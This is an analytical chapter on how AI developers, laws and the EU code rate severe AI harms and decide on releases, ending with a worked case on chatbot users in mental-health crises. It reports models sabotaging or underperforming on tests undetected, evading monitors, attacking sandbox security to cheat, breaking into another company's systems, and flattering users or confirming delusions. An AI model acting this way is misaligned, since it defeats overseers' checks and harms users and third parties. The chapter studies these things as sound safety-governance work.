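Limited aggregation can't give every risk a fixed score. With Tomlin's numbers, ten severe impairments outweigh one death and 100 mild impairments at least match ten severe ones, but one death outweighs any number of mild impairments. No three scores can satisfy all of these comparisons. Separate scales avoid ranking distress against death, but a fixed boundary between the scales would also separate harms that are nearly equal. Assessors would have to compare those harms directly, given the actual alternatives. HUDERIA's approach allows this, since assessors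 who follow it consider both grave harms to few people and lesser harms to many.

A ceiling on individual risk is a simplified version of the *ex ante* view. Frick's theory compares the strongest objections to the available options, so it has no fixed limit. A treatment with a 1 in 100 risk of death could be acceptable if it gave the same patients their best chance of survival. A ceiling would therefore need to apply to the risk that remains after counting each person's own benefits.

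An assessor who cares about both individual danger and total harm could apply the ceiling first and then rank the remaining risks on one scale. The British nuclear limit, for example, would rule out the dosing tool but not the assistant, which would still rank high because of its expected deaths. The ceiling protects the small group only from risks above it, so among the remaining risks, enough mild distress could still outweigh a death.

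## From a rating to a release decision

A company deciding whether to release an AI model rarely ranks every harm the model could do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that concentrates on a few kinds of disaster. They all go through roughly the same four steps, shown here for biological weapons:

1. Define a harm large enough to count, such as thousands of deaths.
2. Work out which abilities of a model could lead to that harm. A model might, for example, coach someone with basic scientific training through making a known pathogen.
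3. Test the model for those abilities before release.
4. Attach a response to each level of ability. At one level the developer might have to add safeguards before release, and at the next it might have to stop development.

The company uses magnitude and breadth only in the first step, when it selects the corner of the matrix where harms are grave and affect many people, and sets the rest aside. After that, it grades what the model can do, not how much harm would follow. The medical chatbot that kills five people and the voice assistant that mishears twenty million both fall outside that corner, so the company never has to decide which is worse.

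### What OpenAI counts as severe harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For bodily harm, this definition sets a minimum on both axes, with grave injury as the minimum severity and thousands of people as the minimum number affected.

The financial half has no minimum loss per person. If "hundreds of billions" starts at $200 billion, 200 million people losing $1,000 each would be enough. OpenAI therefore adds up modest financial losses across people. It includes distress and inconvenience only if they cost enough to count as economic damage.

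OpenAI's two figures also imply an exchange rate between deaths and dollars. If "thousands" starts at 2,000, then $200 billion in damage equates to $100 million per death. That is 100 times the rate implied by the middle levels of the rubric that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts. OpenAI may have picked two round figures because both sounded disastrous, but the choice affects which risks are included.

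### The five criteria

A harm can be severe and still not get a threshold. OpenAI puts an ability in a "Tracked Category", which it tests for at each covered release, only if the risk meets five criteria. The last column of the table applies these criteria to the hypothetical medical chatbot, assuming it now has hundreds of millions of users and could kill thousands of them.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Wrong drug doses |
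|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | A causal path from the ability to severe harm | Met |
| **Measurable** | Tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Probably met, since testers can check the doses |
| **Severe** | A plausible scenario in which the harm reaches the definition | Met, at this number of users |
| **Net new** | An outcome that nobody could achieve at that scale, with those resources or at that cost using the tools of about 2021 | Doubtful, since people already get wrong doses from other sources |
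| **Instantaneous or irremediable** | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can remedy | Doubtful, since the company could withdraw the chatbot after the first deaths |

The chatbot would probably get no threshold, even with thousands of lives at stake. The fifth criterion is the most restrictive for harms of this kind. Although each death is irreversible, the first does not make the rest inevitable.

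Three categories met all of OpenAI's criteria in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up the research that produces better models. OpenAI also keeps a list of "Research Categories" for abilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't meet all the criteria yet. Two of them are sandbagging, where a model does worse on a test than it could, and long-range autonomy, where a model carries out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

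Nuclear and radiological weapons moved to the research list in the same revision. Few harms rate higher on both magnitude and breadth, but OpenAI can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and building a bomb also requires fissile material and specialised equipment. A harm can therefore lose its threshold because it is hard to test for or hard to bring about, even if it would kill a great many people.

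### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) treated persuasion as one of its four main categories. A model would reach the top level if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests.

In 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risk categories it tracks. It argued that many of the problems need solutions across society, and that persuasion doesn't fit its criteria for severe harm. It didn't say which criterion persuasion fails, but it may well be the fifth, which requires the harm to be immediate or irreversible. An influence campaign usually works gradually, and its victims can change their minds. OpenAI still bans the use of its products to manipulate political views and investigates people who try.

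The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. He accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but denied that this excuses the developer. He also asked OpenAI's own model o3 to assess the reasoning and got back a recommendation to restore persuasion, at least as a research category.

The answer may depend on how persuasive the model is. For ordinary propaganda, OpenAI has a reasonable case, since the damage depends on who runs the campaign and how widely it spreads, which a test before release can't measure. The case is weaker for a model at the old top level, which could talk almost anyone into acting against their interests. Such a model could presumably talk a laboratory worker into handing over a pathogen, which could lead to the mass deaths that OpenAI does track.

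### High and Critical

OpenAI grades each tracked category at two levels. "High" abilities significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes. "Critical" abilities create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| **Biological and chemical** | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
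| **Cybersecurity** | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal alone |
| **AI self-improvement** | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

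OpenAI doesn't use a death count to separate the High and Critical columns. In biology, a High model makes attacks with known agents more likely and more frequent, and a Critical one could enable someone to develop a new agent capable of killing millions. The levels therefore mix likelihood with severity, but OpenAI doesn't score either one separately. No victims are described in the self-improvement row, where OpenAI's concern is that new abilities and risks could appear faster than people can identify and control them.

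To test for biological risk, OpenAI checks whether a model can supply sensitive information at five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to releasing the weapon. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users could later find better ways to bring them out.

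The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. It judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

At the High level, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. At the Critical level, they must also do so during development. OpenAI doesn't specify what probability counts as sufficient, unlike the researchers who have proposed quantitative thresholds. It also allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would then have to announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and judge that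 the overall risk of severe harm had not meaningfully increased.

### The earlier release rule

The 2023 version had a simpler rule. OpenAI scored each category as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after adding safeguards. It would release a model only if every score after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing one only if every such score was high or lower.

The 2025 version removed the "low" and "medium" ratings and the model's second score. A model can now be released while still rated High.

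This may permit much the same releases as before, because strong safeguards could have lowered a high score to medium under the old rule. The new version also makes it clearer that a filter that blocks questions about pathogens reduces the risk but leaves the underlying knowledge in the model, and an attacker who stole the model might remove the filter. But outsiders no longer have a named level of remaining risk to check, so they have to rely on OpenAI's judgement of what is sufficient.

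### Astra, the first model at Critical

OpenAI first had to apply its top level, Critical, in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August), it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Astra was one reason for the slowdown. Another was that AI agents running one of OpenAI's cyber tests had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, though Astra was not one of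 the models involved.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company had concluded by 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100 per cent on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them to run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI still judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the launch two days later.

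The safeguards had improved. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, researchers gave each model very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56 per cent of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI also restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities and added monitors that can stop a task.

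Other results were less reassuring. OpenAI reported that Astra could do badly on tests without detection when researchers told it to, and that it sometimes evaded the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The refusal rate also means that 8.5 per cent of the trick requests got past the model, leaving other safeguards to catch them. These figures show that protection improved, but they are not estimates of the chance of severe harm, and they do not show how OpenAI decided that protection was good enough.

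In 2025, OpenAI promised that if a model reached Critical, it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before that happened. Eleven days after it could no longer rule out Critical for Astra, OpenAI was still planning to "evolve" the framework. The pauses suggest that the company took the threshold seriously. But it worked out what a Critical model would need while preparing Astra for release, so it had no standard set in advance against which to check the decision.

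### Casualty thresholds in American law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, sets a much lower bar. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

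The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things: (1) gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; (2) evades the control of its developer or user; or (3) without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that amounts to a crime such as murder, assault, extortion or theft.

A wrong drug dose would probably not qualify even if one faulty update killed 60 patients, because an honest mistake is not murder. So the law has a second filter, based on how the harm happens rather than how bad it is.

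SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they can face a fine if they don't follow it. It doesn't ban the release of a model that poses such a risk. Each company decides how much risk is acceptable, using the state's definition of the harm.

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter about release. The version that the state legislature passed in 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments then removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's. They lowered the number of victims in the threshold to match California's, which is more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

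According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI*, Anthropic's draft bill would let the federal government block a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

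Blocking a product is a drastic power, and companies need to know when the government can use it, so a sharp limit makes sense. But nobody can forecast cyber damage precisely enough to tell $900 million from $1.1 billion. Officials and developers would probably argue about which scenario to consider, and that choice would determine whether the model exceeded the limit.

### Risk acceptance in the European Union

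The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has no casualty threshold. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. These developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

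For each risk, the developer decides in advance how much of it to accept. It normally does this by defining tiers of model ability, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The developer then compares the model with the tiers, allows a safety margin for error, and goes ahead only if it finds every systemic risk acceptable. Otherwise it must take further measures, such as restricting the model, withdrawing it or not releasing it.

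This is a firmer release rule than California's, although the developer still chooses the tiers. Two companies could sign the same code, run the same tests and reach different decisions because one of them accepts more risk.

### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI wrote a second document to satisfy these two sets of rules. It announced the document on 28 May and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

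OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that include more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. California's definition is similar but also counts serious injuries. An attack that blinded 60 people and killed nobody would therefore meet California's casualty threshold but not OpenAI's, though OpenAI might still count it under its broader phrase "severe harm".

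The new bar for deaths is at least 40 times lower than the old one, if "thousands" means 2,000 or more. For money it is about 200 times lower. But the ability levels hardly changed. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, tier 2 repeats the description of High almost word for word, and tier 3 repeats Critical.

If OpenAI had derived its capability thresholds from the size of the harm, a lower bar for harm should have produced lower thresholds. It didn't, and a reasonable explanation is that a model that helps a novice make a pathogen might lead to 50 deaths or 50,000, depending on the pathogen and the response, and testing the model can't establish which. If so, the casualty figure mainly helps OpenAI choose the categories and has little influence on how it grades a model afterwards.

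The release rule is more explicit than in the Preparedness Framework. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until it has added measures that reduce the risk enough. It considers both the scale and the probability of harm, and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that the model had. It gives no figure for an acceptable level of risk.

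OpenAI again covers manipulation because the European code requires it, but it has no working tiers for that risk. It calls its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. A developer can therefore recognise a risk as systemic without setting a level at which it would stop a release.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has no casualty figure. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic addresses the figures in SB 53 in a separate document.

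Four thresholds follow from this. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and the other for new ones whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers automated research, and applies if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation has probably doubled the pace of AI progress.

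At each threshold, Anthropic lists the measures it plans to take itself and those it thinks the whole industry should take to keep the risk low. It doesn't promise to meet the second set on its own. The first version of the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic changed this commitment in February 2026.

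Anthropic's reason was that the public faces the combined risk from every developer. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. This could well be true, but a rival could give the same reason for carrying on, and then nobody would pause. Anthropic does promise to follow the stricter measures in some situations where it is confident that its competitors are doing so too.

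Anthropic must still explain its decision. In its published Risk Reports, it assesses the overall risk from its models and states whether it believes the benefits to the world justify that risk. So the decision depends partly on how much good Anthropic expects a model to do, which a matrix of harms doesn't include.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and models that might undermine human control. For several kinds of misuse, a level depends on whether the model would add expected harm "at severe scale", but the company doesn't specify how many victims that means. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind defines a threshold for manipulation, which a model reaches if it can substantially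 and systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

| Framework | Harm covered | Release rule |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025** | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Release a High or Critical model only if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| **OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026** | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Release only if the remaining risk is acceptable |
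| **Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026** | The most severe harms, such as existential threats; no figure | Explain whether benefits justify the risk; no promise to follow the industry-wide measures alone |
| **Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025** | Severe harm; no figure | Release a model at a critical level only after an internal body finds the safety case adequate |

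A "safety case" is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. All four rules leave the release decision to the developer's own judgement. A company could meet any of the casualty figures in the table's middle column and still release the model if it trusted its safeguards.

### What a single-incident rule leaves out

Accumulated harm can far exceed a casualty threshold without triggering it if the threshold applies only to single incidents. Suppose an AI system causes 30 separate accidents in a year, each killing 40 people. The total is 1,200 deaths, but none of the accidents would trigger a threshold of more than 50 deaths per incident.

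The rule also separates the two systems that each cause 1,000 expected deaths a year. The assistant with a billion users causes deaths one at a time, while the other model might help with an attack that could kill a million people at once. Only the attack could count as catastrophic under California's definition.

A steep criterion line on an F-N curve expresses the same aversion to disasters, but gradually. A single-incident rule sets a sharp threshold. If the threshold is 51 deaths, a single event that kills 51 people meets it, but one that kills 50 doesn't, and neither do two events that kill 51 people in total.

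The result then depends largely on what counts as one incident. If a faulty update makes a model help 60 different fraudsters steal $20 million each, the losses total $1.2 billion. That is above California's financial threshold if an assessor treats the update as the incident, but each theft falls below the threshold if counted separately. The deepfake ratings in the study by Gomez and colleagues had the same ambiguity.

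Legislators have practical reasons to use single incidents. A bombing or a power cut has a date, a place and usually a traceable cause, so a court can ask whether a model contributed to it. When a harm builds up over years, separating the model's effect from everything else that changed is much harder. Product liability and consumer law can also deal with repeated small harms if the victims can show what caused them.

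OpenAI's original definition of severe harm doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, but the requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable has a similar effect. It is easier for sudden disasters to meet than for harms that a company could stop partway, so 1,200 deaths in 30 accidents might fit the definition but not meet this requirement. The European code leaves more room for gradual harms because it refers to public health, fundamental rights and society, although it names only four risks that every developer must assess.

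### Orphan risks and the case for a narrow focus

In 2026 Andrew Maynard, a professor at Arizona State University who studies the risks of new technology, argued that frameworks of this kind leave "orphan risks", which matter to people but don't fit the categories an organisation measures, so nobody may be clearly responsible for them. A gradual loss of trust, skills or independence could be one, because it doesn't kill people on a particular day, has no obvious monetary cost and might never appear in a test of a model's abilities.

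The developers answer that one document doesn't have to cover everything. OpenAI says its wider safeguards address many harms below the "severe" line, which it set high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic likewise points to its usage policy and research on social effects, and wants to keep its scaling policy focused on the measures that matter most for catastrophic risk.

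A good argument for this is that a company can learn from common harms. If a chatbot gives bad financial advice to one user in 10,000, complaints and usage data will reveal the problem, and the company can fix it before most users come across it. Nobody can learn about an engineered pandemic that way. OpenAI notes that for new kinds of risk, a developer may need strong safeguards against harms that have never happened. Specialists who can test for such harms are also scarce, and if they had to spend equal time on every complaint, they could have too little left for the rare disasters.

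Learning from common harms requires someone to measure them and to have the authority to act on the results. OpenAI does measure some of these harms. It tested Astra for lesser harms before release and reported that the model handled requests for help with fraud or violent attacks better than its predecessor did, and applied age-appropriate limits for users under 18 more consistently. OpenAI also runs release tests for emotional reliance on its chatbots.

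But the overview describes progress from one model to the next, and doesn't give a level of harm to teenagers or fraud victims that would have stopped the launch. A model may be better than the last one and still be bad. A cyber threshold, by contrast, gave the Safety Advisory Group grounds to demand more safeguards regardless of how the previous model had done. Maynard's criticism seems strongest for harms without such a threshold. A team may be working on these harms, but it has no agreed point at which it can hold up a release.

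A company could keep its narrow framework for disasters and still fill this gap. It would need to set limits for some lesser harms, name the person who decides when a model exceeds them, and publish the results. The response to exceeding a limit could be less drastic than a ban, such as a smaller initial release or a delay for younger users. This would slow the developer somewhat, and it would have to defend its choice of limits in public, which may be part of why companies prefer to report improvements.

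### METR's review of a "low" rating

If the final decision depends on judgement, outsiders need some way to check it. Anthropic tried to provide one for its "low" rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings. This is the risk that a model with important work and access to sensitive systems might pursue goals its developers didn't intend and cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument on eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company would probably limit the damage from most of what remains. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes.

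METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR had questioned the method but affirmed the rating.

METR agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

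That makes the agreement less reassuring. If a method would give "low" whether the risk was low or high, the rating tells us little, and METR's confidence must have some other basis. A rating that rests on limited abilities is also likely to become outdated, because the next model may be more capable. A low rating would then have to depend more on the safeguards and the training that METR found less convincing.

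The review also shows how much a checker's access matters. METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would have seen the same rating but formed too favourable a view of the monitoring behind it.

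## A worked case: rare crises among chatbot users

Some people talk to a chatbot while they are suicidal, psychotic or manic. They are a tiny share of users but still many people, and a bad reply could contribute to a death. Chatbots can also do mild harm to far more people, for example by agreeing with a user's wrong guess about what a friend is thinking. Comparing these harms means measuring how severe each is and how many people it affects, estimating how likely it is, and deciding what should delay a release.

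### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimated how many users show possible signs of three problems in a given week. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Headcount, October 2025 | Extrapolation to September 2026 |
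|---|---|---|---|
| **Psychosis or mania** | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| **Suicidal planning or intent** | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| **Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT** | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column is an extrapolation that applies the 2025 percentages to the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI announced in September 2026. The mix of users and the way ChatGPT replies may have changed a good deal in between. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), published the same month, mentions "more than one billion" weekly ChatGPT users. Using one billion would lower the extrapolated figures by a sixth.

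Adding up the rows would count some people more than once, because one user can show signs of several problems. In October 2025, the number of different people was between 1.2 million and about 3 million a week. Multiplying by 52 wouldn't give a reliable yearly figure either. If 1.2 million people showed suicidal signs each week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they were always different people.

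The unit of measurement also affects how rare the problem looks. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01 per cent of messages, one-seventh of the rate among users.

OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, partly because it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. When a condition is this rare, even a small rate of false alarms can produce more false cases than real ones. If 160,000 of the 800 million users really had signs of psychosis or mania, a system that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent of everyone else would flag 144,000 real cases and 400,000 false ones. The total, 544,000, is close to the 560,000 that OpenAI's percentage implies. OpenAI doesn't give its actual rate of false alarms, and any cases its system missed would make the true number higher.

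### People in distress and people harmed

These figures count people who may be in distress, not people whom ChatGPT has harmed. OpenAI counted possible signs of an emergency, whatever the person had come for, although Windows Central described the 560,000 as users "actively turning to the AI bot for mental health help". A crisis may have begun long before the person opened the chatbot, which might then help, make no difference or make things worse. To get the number harmed, an assessor has to multiply the number in crisis by the share whom the chatbot leaves worse off than they would have been without it, just as asteroid researchers multiply exposure by vulnerability.

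Distress is common, so it is hard to establish how people would have fared without the chatbot. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a US government study in which 18.1 per cent of adolescents aged 13 to 17 had a major depressive episode in 2023, and 40 per cent of those got no treatment. Many of them would bring existing distress to any service they used every day.

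OpenAI's test results don't give the missing share. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its updated GPT-5 model behaved as the company wanted 91 per cent of the time. But OpenAI chose those conversations because earlier models had handled similar ones badly, so failures should be rarer in ordinary use. A reply can also fall short of the company's standard without hurting anyone. We therefore can't apply the 9 per cent failure rate to 1.2 million people and conclude that ChatGPT harms 108,000 of them a week. OpenAI estimated that bad replies in real suicide and self-harm conversations had fallen by 65 per cent, but without the starting rate, nobody outside the company can work out how many remain.

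Evidence that a chatbot caused a particular crisis comes mostly from individual cases. IBTimes Singapore's *The Chatbot That Took Over a User's Life* describes a clinical report from December 2025 about a 26-year-old woman who used ChatGPT to "resurrect" her dead brother. She developed delusions, recovered after hospital treatment and antipsychotic drugs, and relapsed when she went back to the chatbot. The timing of the relapse makes a causal link more plausible, but one case can't rule out other explanations or show how often this happens.

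Journalists and lawyers have collected more cases. An October 2026 report by The Wall Street Journal linked long ChatGPT conversations in the previous year to at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. At least 13 lawsuits alleged harm from GPT-4o, an older model. These reports don't establish that the chatbot caused each incident, and they would miss any death nobody had connected with a chatbot.

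SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) covers an August 2026 review in which Alexander Diel, John Torous, Pim Cuijpers and others examined 119 papers on chatbots and mental health. They catalogued 22 types of harm but found it still unclear how often problems such as sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) occur and how much these problems affect users.

Better evidence would come from following people over time. With participants' consent, researchers could compare similar people who do and don't use chatbots and check who later needs emergency care. A company could also randomly assign users to two versions of a model and follow up on their health. This would show which version is safer, but not whether either is better than no chatbot. Mills Rodrigo blames much of the current lack of knowledge on the companies, which hold the conversation data and share little of it.

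### Mild and severe cases in Claude conversations

Anthropic has measured a related problem, "disempowerment", from mild to severe. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) define it as holding inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgements that aren't truly one's own, or acting against one's own values. They looked for it in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025.

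One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For beliefs, the levels were roughly as follows:

- **None:** the chatbot gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings.
- **Mild:** it flatters the user or lets a small factual error pass.
- **Moderate:** it supports a questionable belief or gives biased information.
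- **Severe:** it confirms a delusion or makes up information.

These levels describe a single conversation, so a rating doesn't rise just because more people are affected. They therefore suit a magnitude axis better than the expert survey's rubric, which counted the number of people affected as part of severity. But they rate only the potential for harm. A "severe" rating means the conversation could badly distort someone's beliefs, whether or not it did.

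Anthropic published approximate rates for each level. The last column divides the mild rate by the severe one.

| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Mild cases per severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs** | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 22 |
| **Value judgements** | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 30 |
| **Actions** | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 128 |

If harms add up across people, the last column also shows how much worse a severe case must be than a mild one for the two groups to do equal total harm. For beliefs, severe distortion does more total harm only if a severe case is more than 22 times as bad as a mild one. That seems likely when the severe case is a confirmed delusion and the mild one is an uncorrected statistic. For actions, the threshold is 128 times, and it is less obvious that severe cases exceed it.

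The severe rates are also the most sensitive to rating errors. Over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a moderate case rated as severe is still within one level. Moderate cases of potentially distorted action are about 53 times as common as severe ones. If the model rated 1 per cent of moderate cases as severe, those errors would make up about half of the cases rated severe.

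Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, and found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about 720 in the sample, and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, or about 270. Some users had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, and then regretted it. Others had acted on conspiracy theories. The researchers think these rates are probably too low, because people who regret a decision may never tell the chatbot. But an AI model classified these cases too, and nobody checked with the users.

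The rates are per conversation, so they can't be converted into a number of people without knowing how many conversations each person had. Sharma and colleagues instead imagined a service with 100 million conversations a day. At their rates, about 76,000 of those would have severe potential to distort beliefs, and about 1.7 million would have mild potential.

The risk varied widely by topic and by how vulnerable the user was. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis, and the potential for distortion generally rose with vulnerability. An average over all conversations, 40 per cent of which involve software, hides most of this variation.

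### The same harms on three grids

A simple example shows how the choice of breadth measure affects the rating. It compares two hypothetical harms in one week among 800 million users:

- **Grave harm:** the chatbot's replies worsen the crises of 5 per cent of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning or intent, or 60,000 people.
- **Mild harm:** the chatbot leaves 1 in 60 users with a minor false belief, or about 13.3 million people. Users in crisis are as likely to be affected as anyone else.

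The 5 per cent figure is invented, and the 1 in 60 figure comes from the Claude study, although there it was the rate of conversations with the potential to mislead.

The grave harm scores 3 for magnitude and the mild one scores 1. Breadth scores 1 if the harm affects under 0.1 per cent of the group or under 10,000 people, 3 if it affects over 1 per cent or over a million people, and 2 for anything in between. Adding the two scores gives a total, where 2 or 3 is low, 4 is medium, 5 is high and 6 is very high. Adding scores like this has all the faults of adding ordinal numbers, but many organisations do it.

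| Breadth measured as | Grave harm | Mild harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of all users** | 0.0075%: 3 + 1 = 4 (medium) | 1.7%: 1 + 3 = 4 (medium) |
| **Headcount** | 60,000: 3 + 2 = 5 (high) | 13.3 million: 1 + 3 = 4 (medium) |
| **Share of users with suicidal signs** | 5%: 3 + 3 = 6 (very high) | 1.7%: 1 + 3 = 4 (medium) |

The grave harm's rating rises from medium to very high when its prevalence is measured among the people at risk instead of all users, although the harm itself hasn't changed. It ties with the spread of minor false beliefs in the all-user measure because it is worse for each victim but less widespread. Among the people at risk, it is both worse for each victim and more widespread.

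A company that reports only the share of all users harmed will therefore make rare crises look least serious. Counting the people harmed corrects this for a very large service but not for a small one. A chatbot with 8 million users and the same fault would harm 600 people, which scores 1 for breadth and lowers the rating to medium again. A suicidal person would be in equal danger with either chatbot, and only the share of vulnerable users harmed reflects that.

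That measure has its own weakness because somebody has to decide in advance who is vulnerable. Mills Rodrigo notes anecdotal evidence that people with no history of mental illness can develop delusions while using chatbots. Many of the victims might come from the much larger group that looked safe, as in Rose's prevention paradox.

*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media gave the service that rating in October after finding failures in five areas. A rating for a vulnerable group such as teenagers doesn't depend on how many adults use ChatGPT safely, so it can be severe even if the average user faces little risk.

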